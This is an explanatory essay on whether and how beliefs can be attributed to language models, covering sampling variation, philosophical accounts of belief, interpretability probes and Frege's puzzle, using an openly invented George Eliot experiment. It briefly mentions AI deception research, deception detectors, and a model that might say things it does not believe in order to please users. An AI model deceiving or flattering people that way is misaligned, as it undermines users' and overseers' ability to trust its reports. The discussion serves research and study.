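# Attributing beliefs to language models: context, vocabulary and translation

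## What a belief report about a language model says

A belief report states what someone or something takes to be true, in the form "S believes that P". People make such reports about each other, about animals, and about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. For example, a user might remark that the chatbot thinks the museum opens at nine, or a safety researcher might write that a model believed it was being tested. Many of these reports are loose talk, but some have to be taken literally. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, point out that several faults researchers look for in these systems are defined partly in terms of belief. Deception, for example, requires knowingly misleading someone.

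Philosophers have argued since the 1890s over why a belief report can seem true when it uses one name for a person and false when it uses another. Language models provide new cases, because their answers can change with the names, wording and language of a question. An experimenter can also ask a model the same question a thousand times, which would be impractical with a human subject.

### How a language model produces an answer

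A language model is an artificial neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on its input and on many adjustable numbers called weights. The input is text split into tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes how training sets the weights. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce the network's prediction error, and the process repeats over what is often trillions of words of text. Given "To be or not to", a trained model might assign the highest probability to "be". Developers then train the network further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its replies, which turns it from a device for continuing text into an assistant that answers questions. After this training,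 ordinary conversations do not change the weights.

A conversation changes the activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way from input to output. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises that list at each layer based on the other tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the numbers for "it" come to encode that the word refers to the class. Activations depend on the weights and on the prompt, which is all the text given to the model, including earlier turns of the conversation. The user may not see the whole prompt. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) describes how the software around a model can place an introduction before the user's question, so two people who type the same words into two products may be sending different prompts.

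The network outputs a probability for each possible next token. A program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. This random choice, called sampling, is the main reason the same question gets different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, so the answers should be identical, but in practice they often differ. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the remaining variation to the server's workload. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a sum, and that order can change with the number of requests the server handles together. *LLM-42*, by Gond, Kamath and colleagues, gives the same explanation. The differences are usually tiny, but when two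 tokens have almost the same probability, they can change which one is chosen, and every later token is then based on a different text.

### Belief reports, propositions and credences

The opening example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* is "Jill believes that Jack broke his crown." The sentence names a believer and then gives a proposition in the clause after "that". A proposition is what a sentence expresses and what a believer takes to be true. If one passenger claims that the last train leaves at eleven and another denies it, the second rejects the same proposition that the first accepts, and a third could assert it in German. Philosophers disagree about how finely to divide propositions. Frege's puzzle, in particular, concerns whether "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is strong" express one proposition or two.

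An evaluator is a person or program that makes a belief report about a model. The evaluator's context consists of its purposes, its assumptions and, usually, the conversation it is taking part in. Engineers often use "context" to mean the prompt, which can cause confusion because the model receives the prompt but may never receive the evaluator's context.

Beliefs also come in degrees. Someone who is 70 percent sure of rain has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain. We can infer people's credences from their decisions, especially their bets. For example, a friend might offer to pay you £2 if it rains and collect £1 from you if it doesn't. If your credence in rain is c, your expected gain in pounds is 2c − (1 − c), or 3c − 1, so the bet is worth taking when c exceeds one third. In general, a bet that gains r points or loses one is worth taking when c exceeds 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder offer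 language models bets of this kind. A plain belief report doesn't specify a credence, because "she believes it will rain" fits a credence of 0.99 and perhaps also one of 0.7.

### From an answer to a belief

If a neighbour says yes when asked whether the pharmacy opens on Sundays, we report that she believes the pharmacy opens on Sundays. This step is so ordinary that we hardly notice it is an inference. Kripke (1979), in *A Puzzle About Belief*, stated it explicitly as the disquotational principle: if a normal speaker of English, after reflection, sincerely assents to the sentence "P", then that speaker believes that P. Disquotation means removing the quotation marks, to move from a sentence someone accepts to a belief that person has.

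In the principle, a normal speaker is one who uses the words in the standard way. Reflection rules out slips and momentary confusion, and sincerity rules out lying, acting and irony. The sentence must also be free of words such as "you" and "I", whose reference changes with the speaker. Because people change their minds, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds an index for time, so that assent at noon shows belief at noon. Salmon's *A Note on Kripke's Puzzle about Belief* adds the condition that circumstances be normal. Kripke also stated a stronger version, in which a speaker who is not reticent is disposed to assent to "P" if and only if the speaker believes that P. On that version, a failure to assent shows a lack of belief.

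It is not obvious that a language model meets these conditions. The clearest worry is that the model is acting. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. It is also unclear what counts as assent when the answer is a random draw. A model can answer both yes and no within a second, from the same weights and the same prompt, so we can't explain the difference as a change of mind or a lapse of attention, as we would with a person.

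### The George Eliot example

George Eliot was the pen name of the novelist Mary Ann Evans, who was born in Warwickshire, England. In a hypothetical experiment with invented results, a researcher asks a language model many times whether George Eliot was born in Warwickshire. Each question starts a fresh conversation, and the model must immediately answer yes or no. It says yes in 96 percent of samples. It says yes in 58 percent when the question uses the name Mary Ann Evans instead, and in 81 percent when the researcher asks the original question in French.

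An evaluator now writes, "The model believes that George Eliot was born in Warwickshire." The sentence contains no percentage or prompt, and it uses only one of the two names. It is also in English, although some of the answers were in French, so an evaluator who relies on the French answers needs translation as well as disquotation. Kripke built a separate argument on the translation step.

The percentages describe outputs and change with settings unrelated to George Eliot, so the report should not be read as shorthand for a credence of 0.96. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities of the two answers and rescales them. If the invented figures come from temperature 1, they become 99.8, 66 and 95 percent at 0.5. At temperature 0 the model's output is yes every time for all three questions, so the differences disappear from the outputs although the weights and prompts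 are the same. Millière and Buckner report Keeling and Street's more general version of this problem, which is that the probability of a token is not the same thing as the credence in a proposition, and there is no accepted method for deriving the credence from the probability.

"The model" is also ambiguous. It can mean the weights, which every conversation shares, or an instance, which is the weights together with one particular conversation. A report about the weights has to account for all the samples at once. For a report about an instance, disquotation with its time index might give a different result for each sample, in which case the same weights would support one instance that believes Mary Ann Evans was born in Warwickshire and another that does not.

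A belief report can be read as a kind of forecast. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* adopts the view that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. Given the report about George Eliot, we would expect the model to place her on a map of Midlands writers and to object to a biography that says she was born in Kent. Shanahan was more sceptical. He argued that a simple question-answering program that replies "Burundi" when asked which country lies south of Rwanda does not literally believe anything about Burundi, because the network at its core only models which words tend to follow which, and the program around it cannot check words against the world. He thought it harmless to say casually that the program "knew" the answer. He was writing about the simple systems of 2022 and early 2023, and he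 left open that such words might literally apply to a more elaborate one.

### Three sources of variation

Suppose that several evaluators study the invented model, and some write that it believes George Eliot was born in Warwickshire while others write that it does not. Their reports might differ because the prompt changes whatever in the model amounts to its view of the birthplace. This is a stronger claim than that the prompt changes the model's state, which is trivially true because any new word alters the activations. If the stronger claim is right, related answers within one conversation should change together. For example, an instance that denies that Mary Ann Evans was born in Warwickshire should look for her baptism in another county's records, while one that affirms it should look in Warwickshire's.

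Smolin and Wilder found movement of this sort in two models. For a given case they had the model write five separate stretches of reasoning, and after each stretch they sampled several estimates of a probability. About half of the variation in the estimates for a single case went with the stretch of reasoning that came before. Sampling had sent the instances down different paths, and their later answers differed accordingly. (The existing text may of course constrain the next answer without anything that deserves the name of belief. To limit this, the experimenters did not ask for a numerical estimate during the reasoning.)

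It is also possible that one state lies behind all the answers and shows itself unevenly. Cognitive scientists separate competence, what a system is able to do, from performance, what it does on an occasion; a student who knows the date of a battle may still get it wrong in a noisy room. The invented model offers a clean case. It answers at once, so the 96 percent of yeses and the 4 percent of noes to the first question come from the same activations, apart from rounding, and only the draw differs. Whether the gap between 96 and 58 has a similar explanation is harder to tell. Smolin and Wilder's statistical model shows why. They represent the degree of belief by a single number z between 0 and 1 and let each question j have its own way of turning z into answers:

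logit Pr(yes to question j) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z)

Here logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). The number αⱼ measures how far a particular wording shifts the answers towards yes, and βⱼ, which must be positive, measures how closely the answers follow z. If z is 0.9 and every β is 1, α values of about 0.98, −1.87 and −0.75 reproduce the invented 96, 58 and 81 percent. But three free numbers can reproduce any three percentages, so the fit alone is no evidence of a single belief.

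The evidence has to come from many cases, and one could get it by asking the same three questions about a hundred other writers with pen names. If a single state underlies the answers, the same α and β for each question should fit every writer, and an evaluator should be able to estimate z from two of the answers about a writer and predict the third. If using the birth name sharply lowers the share of yeses for George Eliot but doesn't lower it at all for other writers about whom the model is equally confident, that would be evidence against the hypothesis, and the model may instead connect different information with each of her names.

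Smolin and Wilder tested this design on 500 cases in each of three fields: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case, inferred z from some of the answers and predicted the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put outcomes in the right order 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Weaker models did much worse. This is good evidence that a single state can lie behind varied answers, though the questions varied in wording and in the decision at stake, not in the name of the person concerned. It does not rule out a state that changes with the prompt. When they estimated z from one stretch of reasoning and predicted answers that followed another, the predictions usually still had some success, but they were generally better when both came from the same stretch.

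The remaining possibility is that nothing in the model varies and the report's meaning depends on who makes it. A basketball coach and a primary school teacher can disagree over whether a boy is "tall" without either having mismeasured him. Some philosophers hold that belief reports work similarly. According to the theories that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups as contextualist, the setting of a report helps determine how the believer must be thinking of the object for the report to be true. On such a theory, two people could look at the same invented results, disagree about what the model believes, and both be right. A librarian labelling a shelf of George Eliot's novels might say that the model believes she was born in Warwickshire, while a genealogist working through parish registers, where only the name Evans appears, might deny it.

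This predicts that the verdict can change while the record of the model's answers stays exactly the same, and that further sampling will not settle the two evaluators' disagreement. It also means that the evaluator's context cannot explain why the invented model answers yes in 96 percent of samples under one name and 58 percent under the other, because the evaluators' purposes played no part in producing those figures. They would do so only if the genealogist typed an account of her project into the conversation before asking her question, which would change the prompt.

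## What it takes to believe something, and how much variation belief allows

Whether the invented model believes that George Eliot was born in Warwickshire depends partly on what a belief is. Some philosophers identify beliefs with whatever best explains behaviour, some with dispositions to act, think and feel, and others with states inside the believer. None of them requires perfect consistency, because people would then have hardly any beliefs, but they differ on where to look for inconsistency.

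### Belief as the best explanation of behaviour

In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl but nothing about his mind. Lewis described the task as "Given P, the facts about Karl as a physical system, solve for the rest", where the rest is Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts this with Donald Davidson's 1973 version, in which the interpreter may use only Karl's behaviour. Nobody knows enough about a person's brain to attempt Lewis's version, but it is more realistic with a language model, because researchers can inspect every weight and activation. Even all those facts might not single out one solution, a problem that also arises with translation.

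Interpretationism makes the interpreter's method the definition of having beliefs and desires. A system has them if and only if the hypothesis that it does explains its behaviour well. Davidson and Daniel Dennett are the best-known defenders of this view. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give three criteria for explaining well. The hypothesis must be accurate, meaning that its predictions are mostly right; powerful, meaning that it makes predictions in many circumstances that we can specify independently; and tractable, meaning that its predictions are easy to derive. The hypothesis that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground isn't powerful, because we can't tell when the apple has this desire except by its falling. The hypothesis that a woman buys coffee because she wants some does much better. It predicts that she will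 stop after a few cups and may want more tomorrow, and these predictions are far easier to derive from her desire than from atomic physics.

Lederman and Mahowald think an interpretationist can make a similar case for language models. If a prompt introduces Lu as a professor of French history and asks what Lu is like, a model might reply that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. A full explanation of that reply would have to cover the training data and an enormous number of weights. Someone who assumes the model believes Lu is a professor of French history can predict much the same answers with almost no effort.

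This hypothesis can hold even if the model makes some mistakes. If the model makes up the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, it is still useful to say that the model believes this, because we can then predict that it will place Lu's office in Cambridge. If its further answers about Lu were wildly inconsistent, we could no longer use the hypothesis to predict them, and an interpretationist would drop it. If the model were that inconsistent about everything, an interpretationist would conclude that it had no beliefs at all.

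There is therefore no fixed percentage at which belief begins, and we have to compare the belief hypothesis with rival explanations. Suppose the invented model believes the writer was born in Warwickshire, knows both her names and wants to answer truthfully. This hypothesis predicts yes every time, so it is right in 96, 58 and 81 percent of samples, or 78 percent on average. The hypothesis that the model believes she was born elsewhere is right in only 22 percent. Beating that rival is weak evidence, because 51 percent would have been enough. For the question about Mary Ann Evans, a better rival is that the model has no view and answers yes about half the time. The observed 58 percent is much closer to that than to 100. On these figures, an interpretationist has good reason to accept the belief report when it uses the name George Eliot, but little reason when it uses Mary Ann Evans.

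Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together, because saying yes is evidence of belief only if the speaker wants to tell the truth. This makes variation harder to handle. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein call the instability of models' outputs "potentially the most serious threat" to the idea that they have beliefs and desires, and sketch two replies to it.

One reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent. An instance that is playing chess may want to win and have no interest in poetry, whatever another instance is doing. This reply doesn't help much with the George Eliot experiment. Each conversation contains only a one-word answer, which is too little behaviour to interpret, and all instances that receive the same question are in the same state until the random draw. The reply would be more convincing if the conversations continued and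 each instance stuck to its first answer.

The other reply is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it does not believe. An interpreter who gives this reply must explain why a wish to please leads to more "no" answers with a birth name than with a pen name, and nothing in the example suggests a reason.

Longer tasks give interpreters more behavior to interpret. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. These agents break a goal into steps, test their work and revise the plan when a test fails. It is natural to describe them as having beliefs about the code and a desire to finish the job. But their goals come from the user's instructions, each session typically starts afresh, and training may have left them with competing tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires.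 Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether this description is right.

### Dispositions and in-between belief

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone who tends to act and react in certain ways, whatever brain mechanism is responsible. Superficialism is the view that whether an entity believes something depends entirely on surface facts, not on its deeper architecture. Interpretationism is one version of this view.

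Schwitzgebel's own version defines the surface broadly, to include dispositions to behave, to have conscious experiences and to enter other cognitive states, for instance by drawing an inference. To believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so when asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted at the sight of them and to think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. These dispositions hold only when other things are equal, so a believer might keep quiet to spare the friend's feelings.

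Critics object that a scientific account of belief should describe its underlying mechanism. Schwitzgebel answers that such an account would cover only human, or perhaps mammalian, belief and would rule out aliens and machines as believers merely because they are built differently.

People often have only part of the pattern of dispositions that makes up a belief. A man might insist that the ice will hold his weight and yet keep to the edge of the pond. On Schwitzgebel's account, he is an in-between believer. There is no plain answer to whether he believes it, and describing which dispositions he has is most informative. Since conscious experience is part of the pattern, a system with no experiences could be an in-between believer at best, however consistent its answers were.

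To discuss AI systems without first settling whether they are conscious, Schwitzgebel introduces a second concept, belief*, which leaves experience out. A language model has the belief* that P if it meets roughly these conditions:

- It consistently outputs P, or text with similar content, when someone asks about P directly.
- It frequently outputs P, or text with similar content, when P is relevant to something else it is writing.
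- It rarely denies P or professes ignorance of it, and rarely denies anything that follows straightforwardly from P and its other beliefs*.
- When P and its other beliefs* straightforwardly imply some further claim Q that matters to what it is writing, it commonly outputs Q or enters a state that makes Q easier to output later.
- These dispositions are fairly stable unless new evidence against P appears.

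Schwitzgebel considers the vagueness of "consistently", "frequently" and "rarely" an advantage. He recommends that an attribution of belief* be good enough for the purposes at hand, so two evaluators with different purposes might set different thresholds.

When direct questions in English use the name George Eliot, the invented model does well, answering no in only 4 percent of samples. In French it answers no in 19 percent, which is hard to call rare. The experiment does not test the second, fourth or fifth condition, because it includes no tasks that require the model to use the birthplace and no conversations that continue past the first answer.

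The 42 percent of noes under Mary Ann Evans are harder to classify. If the model also believes* that Mary Ann Evans was George Eliot, her birth in Warwickshire follows from its belief* about where George Eliot was born, and so many noes would count against that belief*. If the model does not believe* that the names refer to one woman, the noes do not count against the belief*. There could therefore be a stronger case for attributing the belief* about George Eliot's birthplace to a model that knew less about the writer.

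Sampling settings cause a further difficulty. At temperature 0, the invented model stops answering no, so it passes the test of direct questions under both names and in both languages. It would be odd if someone could give a model a belief by lowering its temperature. A superficialist could reply that the dispositions must hold across settings as well as questions, or could attribute the belief* to the whole program, including its settings. An account based on what the network computes before the random draw avoids the problem.

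When Schwitzgebel questioned the models available in March 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed to identify the element two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. In one answer it named iron, then counted along the row and correctly reached cobalt. He concluded that such models probably had no belief* on matters like this, although they were stable enough about Paris being the capital of France. Newer models may well pass where those failed, and he expected the boundary between the two kinds of case to move.

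### Shanahan's caution

Shanahan's main reason for doubt was that a bare-bones language model only predicts sequences of words.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with the means of reaching it. Evolution favours organisms that leave more descendants, yet it has produced people who track the truth about some things, because doing so helped. Tracking where writers were born could likewise help a network predict the next word of a biography.

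The reply shows that predicting words is compatible with having beliefs, but not that any model has them. Herrmann and Levinstein say they are open to the possibility that none does. The reply also doesn't answer Shanahan's other point, about checking words against the world. In a 2024 note, Shanahan wrote that he did not hold a reductionist view of language models and that his concern was with how people use words. Read this way, his view is fairly close to Schwitzgebel's. The asterisk in belief* lets people talk about a useful pattern in a model's answers without implying that the model has everything else we associate with human belief.

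### Looking for beliefs inside the model

If a model could track the truth to help it predict words, researchers can look for the part of the network that does this. Representationalists hold that a system believes P when something inside it represents P and helps to cause its behaviour in the way that beliefs do. On this view, a model can believe P even if its outputs vary a lot, as long as the internal state behind them stays the same.

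Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. The researchers then trained probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a network's activations without access to its input. The probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank, with an error rate of only 1.7 percent. Chalmers adds that when researchers altered the activations to represent a white piece on a square instead of a black one, the network's moves fit the altered board.

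A representation of a board is still some way from a belief about it. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal representation should meet before we call it belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each comes in degrees. They look inside the model partly because they doubt that bets reveal its credences, since a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. (Smolin and Wilder are more optimistic about bets.)

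Accuracy requires a probe's readings to be mostly right on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs. For the George Eliot example, a researcher could test a probe on the birthplaces of several hundred famous writers. A wrong reading for George Eliot alone would matter little. But we must already know the answers to the test questions, and on such questions truth tends to coincide with other properties, such as being easy to verify online, which a probe might have learned instead. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that were highly accurate on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent.

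Coherence requires the readings to be consistent with one another. If they are credences, they should roughly obey the laws of probability. A probe that gave 0.95 to "George Eliot was born in Warwickshire" and 0.40 to "George Eliot was not born in Warwickshire" would break those laws, because the two numbers should add up to 1. The method should also work for combined sentences, such as "George Eliot was born in Warwickshire and Charlotte Brontë was born in Yorkshire". Rephrasing a sentence without changing its meaning should not change the reading.

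A good French translation has the same meaning as the English sentence, so different probe readings for the two would be a failure of coherence. Replacing "George Eliot" with "Mary Ann Evans" may or may not preserve the meaning, and whether it does is the question behind Frege's puzzle. If the probe's readings varied in the same way as the answers, the translation gap, between 96 and 81, would therefore be the clearer failure, even though it is the smaller gap.

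Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. A probe trained on sentences about cities and numbers should also detect the model's beliefs about novelists without retraining. This standard is partly practical, because if a model tracked the truth differently for every subject, researchers would have no systematic way to find its beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark looked for a direction of truth, a line through the space of possible activations with true sentences towards one end and false ones towards the other. The direction seemed to differ between affirmative and negative sentences about cities.

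Use requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces text. Researchers can test this by shifting the activations in the direction of falsehood and checking how the output changes. If the invented model uses a representation of the writer's birthplace, the shift should make it answer yes less often. It should also affect other tasks. For example, a model planning a literary holiday for George Eliot's readers should no longer recommend Warwickshire. The general case is harder because the effect of a belief depends on what else the system is doing. True beliefs are useful both for informing people and for deceiving them, and the outputs will be very different.

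Suppose a probe met all four standards and gave a reading of 0.95 under both of the writer's names. The drop from 96 to 58 percent would then arise somewhere between the belief and the answer, and the belief report would be true under either name. If the readings were 0.95 and 0.55, the name would be changing the state itself. Even if the readings agree, the belief and the answer can be only so loosely connected. As Goldstein and Levinstein point out, it is doubtful that an internal representation is a belief if it does not stably guide behaviour across prompts.

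### Why probes are not enough

A barrister can treat her client as innocent throughout a trial without believing that he is. The philosopher Michael Bratman called this kind of attitude acceptance. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that current probes cannot tell whether a model believes a claim or merely accepts it. Accepted claims can also be accurate and coherent, occur across many subjects and influence what the model writes, so they could meet the four standards.

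Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by what changes them. A belief responds to evidence and should stay the same when only the practical stakes change, whereas acceptance depends on the stakes. One could test the invented model by telling it that a stonemason is about to carve its answer on a memorial and, in a separate conversation, showing it a baptism record from another county. If its answer changed when it was told about the stonemason but not when it was shown the record, that would suggest acceptance.

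Beliefs may also be fragmented, meaning that they are available to a person for some tasks but not others. Someone may know her PIN at the cash machine but be unable to recite it over the phone. The gap between George Eliot and Mary Ann Evans could be another example. Friedman and Duede argue that to find out, researchers have to observe behaviour in many different situations, which a probe trained on one set of labelled sentences does not do.

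They also worry that a probe finds the concepts its designers had in mind. In the Othello research, the results depended on whether the probe classified squares as black or white, or relative to whose turn it was. The later work they review has mixed results. For example, Bürger and colleagues found one direction of truth that generalised to new topics and another that depended on whether a sentence was affirmative or negative. Friedman and Duede see no consensus on whether language models have beliefs.

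Their argument is a good reason not to rely on probes alone. It is less damaging to the four standards, because one of them, use, already ties a representation to behaviour, and researchers might design better sets of sentences for training probes. Behavioural tests also have problems. The stonemason is part of the prompt, and the model may treat the story as a cue to play a part. Running a probe during the same test would help show whether the story had changed the model's internal state or only its answer.

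### Logging a model's beliefs

Chalmers uses the term "propositional interpretability" for explaining an AI system in terms of its attitudes to propositions. This requires identifying both the proposition and the system's attitude to it. Knowing which concepts are active in a network is not enough to identify the proposition. If the concepts of killing and humans are both active, the network could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. The attitude matters because believing that a war has started is different from having the goal of starting one.

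Chalmers works with generalized attitudes to avoid arguments about whether machines have minds. These include states that play a similar role to beliefs and desires but need not be mental. A thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal, though few people would say it literally believes or wants anything.

Chalmers's central challenge for researchers is thought logging, or building a second system that takes in the computational facts about a model and lists its attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log may be impossible, since anyone who believes P arguably also believes "P or Q" for every Q. He suggests recording only the most important attitudes, or only those active at the time. Active judgements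 would be in the activations, while standing beliefs, like the ones people keep while asleep, would be in the weights.

No existing method comes close to a general thought log. One technique changes a stored fact by adjusting the network's weights, so that a model's output places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and includes advice to fly there. But Chalmers cites tests from 2022 in which the edited model did not name the Eiffel Tower when asked to complete a sentence about a tower in Rome. The edits also seemed tied to particular words, since the model handled "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. An edit made under the name George Eliot might not carry over to her real name, Mary Ann Evans.

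Chalmers also considers the objection that models are too unreliable to have beliefs. He replies that people also give many wrong answers, and that a model that stably gives the same wrong answer plausibly has a false belief. If a model's answer changes with the prompt, it seems to make different judgements at different times and to have no stable belief. He compares this to Schwitzgebel's in-between believing and suggests that such a model may have "context-relative beliefs", where the context is the prompt rather than the evaluator's purposes.

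On this suggestion, the invented model might believe that the writer was born in Warwickshire relative to prompts that call her George Eliot, but lack that belief relative to prompts that call her Mary Ann Evans. This risks making beliefs too easy to attribute. If every prompt could come with its own belief, no set of answers would be inconsistent, and a belief report would predict nothing beyond the answer we had already seen. The idea is more useful when applied to a whole class of prompts, described in advance, within which many answers fit together. For example, when prompts use the name George Eliot, the model might give Warwickshire as her birthplace in quizzes, on maps and when it corrects biographies.

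The table applies each account to the invented results.

| Account | What counts against belief | Verdict on the example |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism (Lederman and Mahowald) | Inconsistency that makes a rival explanation better | The model probably believes it under the name George Eliot. Under Mary Ann Evans, "no view" fits better. |
| Superficialism (Schwitzgebel) | Missing or contrary behaviour, experience or inference | In-between belief at best, if the model has no conscious experience |
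| Belief* (Schwitzgebel) | Frequent denials, failed inferences, unexplained changes | Close to belief* in English under George Eliot, unless the model also believes* that both names belong to one woman |
| Four standards (Herrmann and Levinstein) | Internal readings that are inaccurate, incoherent, specific to one subject or unused | Undecided without a probe |
| Behaviour across situations (Friedman and Duede) | Answers that follow the stakes and ignore the evidence | Undecided between belief, acceptance and fragmented belief |
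| Propositional interpretability (Chalmers) | Verdicts that depend on the prompt | In-between, perhaps with a belief relative to prompts that use the pen name |
| Shanahan's caution | A bare-bones model that only predicts sequences | No literal belief, though the report is harmless as casual talk |

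## Modes of presentation: thinking of one thing in two ways

Several verdicts on the invented model depended on whether "George Eliot" and "Mary Ann Evans" can be swapped in a belief report. The German logician Gottlob Frege raised the general question in 1892. Philosophers often discuss it using Hesperus and Phosphorus, two ancient names for Venus as seen in the evening and in the morning.

### Frege's puzzle

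A hypothetical ancient astronomer thinks "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" name different bodies. She assents to "Hesperus shines in the evening" and rejects "Phosphorus shines in the evening". The puzzle is that the following premises all look true.

1. Hesperus is Phosphorus.
2. The astronomer believes that Hesperus shines in the evening.
3. The astronomer does not believe that Phosphorus shines in the evening.
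4. If a is b, then replacing the name "a" with the name "b" in a true sentence gives another true sentence.
5. Therefore, by 1, 2 and 4, the astronomer believes that Phosphorus shines in the evening.

The conclusion contradicts premise 3, so at least one premise is false. Premise 1 is a fact of astronomy. Premise 2 follows from disquotation, and premise 3 from Kripke's stronger version, on which a failure to assent shows a lack of belief. Premise 4 is the substitution rule of classical logic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* gives an uncontroversial example of the rule. Istanbul is Constantinople and Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia, so Constantinople does too.

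The astronomer doesn't know premise 1, which explains why she doesn't draw the conclusion herself. But the rule has no premise about what she knows, so her ignorance can't explain how the rule takes us from truths to an apparent falsehood.

The argument also has a version without premise 3. The astronomer assents to "Phosphorus does not shine in the evening", so by disquotation she believes that it doesn't. If, by substitution, she also believes that it does, then she believes a proposition and its negation. That would normally be irrational, but she has made no mistake in reasoning. Further reflection would not help her, because she needs to learn more about the sky.

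Philosophers call a reading of a report opaque if substituting another term for the same thing can change the report's truth, and transparent if it cannot. Suppose a curator points at a portrait of the novelist and tells a colleague, "The model believes that she was born in Warwickshire." This reading is transparent because "she" only picks out the woman, and it would be odd to object that the model has never seen the portrait. A genealogist who writes that the model does not believe Mary Ann Evans was born in Warwickshire probably intends an opaque reading, having chosen that name to indicate how the model thinks of the woman.

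A reporter who knows that two names refer to the same person can still use them to report different beliefs. Gray's *Cognitive Significance* gives the example of Smith, who knew Robert Zimmerman as a child and does not know that he became Bob Dylan. Once we learn that they are the same man, we treat "Dylan is a musician" and "Zimmerman is a musician" as either both true or both false. But we still accept that Smith believes Dylan is a musician and deny that she believes Zimmerman is one. Similarly, an evaluator who knows both of George Eliot's names can still have reason to distinguish between them in reports about a model.

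### A test for difference

A mode of presentation is a way of thinking of an object. The astronomer has at least two for Venus. Frege's puzzle suggests that two modes of presentation differ if a rational thinker can accept a thought involving one while doubting the otherwise identical thought involving the other. By this test, Smith's modes of presentation for "Dylan" and "Zimmerman" differ.

Modes of presentation do not need names. Chalmers, in *Probability and Propositions*, imagines a man, Fred, in a hall of mirrors that contains three red balls. Fred looks at one reflection on his left and another on his right, and wonders whether he is seeing the same ball. He might reasonably give this a credence of one third. If it is the same ball, he is thinking of it in two ways without a word for either.

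Learning that two names belong to one person does not merge the modes of presentation either. Gray describes a woman named Brown who believes that Dylan is Zimmerman but doesn't know where he comes from. Someone tells her, "Dylan is a Minnesotan. But Dylan is not Zimmerman." If she accepts this, she will have no reason to think Zimmerman is a Minnesotan. If the first sentence had used "Zimmerman" instead, she would think Zimmerman is one. The second sentence is the same in both cases, so the first must have affected her differently, even though she still believed that Dylan and Zimmerman were the same man when she heard it.

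One yes and one no from a language model are not enough to apply the test. The invented model gives both answers to the same question about George Eliot, so by that standard the name would differ from itself in mode of presentation. An evaluator could compare how often the model says yes for each name over many samples, or ask about both names in one conversation, where at least the same instance would be accepting one claim and denying the other. The test also assumes a rational thinker. If the model tends to answer no whenever a name is rare, a difference between its answers for the two names may have nothing to do with how it thinks of the novelist.

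Brown's case suggests a further experiment. An evaluator could give the model an invented fact about George Eliot, then tell it that scholars have shown Mary Ann Evans to be someone else, and ask whether the fact is true of Evans. In other conversations, the evaluator would use the name Evans when giving the fact. If the answers follow the name that came with the fact, the model has kept the two names apart, even if it began by affirming that they belong to one woman. This is weaker evidence than it would be with Brown, because the whole conversation is still in the prompt and the model can use the original wording, whereas Brown has to rely on what she took in.

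### Frege: reports about senses

Frege held that a name has a sense as well as a reference. The reference is the object the name stands for, and the sense is the way the name presents that object. "Hesperus is a planet" and "Phosphorus is a planet" are about the same object and are both true, but they express different propositions because the names have different senses. According to Frege, a name after "believes that" refers to its ordinary sense. In premise 2, "Hesperus" therefore refers to one way of thinking of Venus. "Phosphorus" in its place would refer to another, so premise 1 does not justify swapping the names.

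This account has trouble with words such as "I". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bob Smith says, "Alice believes that I will solve an important problem in physics." If "I" has a sense, it is presumably the way Smith thinks of himself, and Alice doesn't think of him in that way. A similar problem arises when many people share a belief about Smith, since they may all think of him differently. A Fregean can reply that the believer's way of thinking only has to be suitably related to the speaker's. It is hard to say what counts as suitable, because requiring the same sense is too strict and requiring only the same reference would bring the puzzle back.

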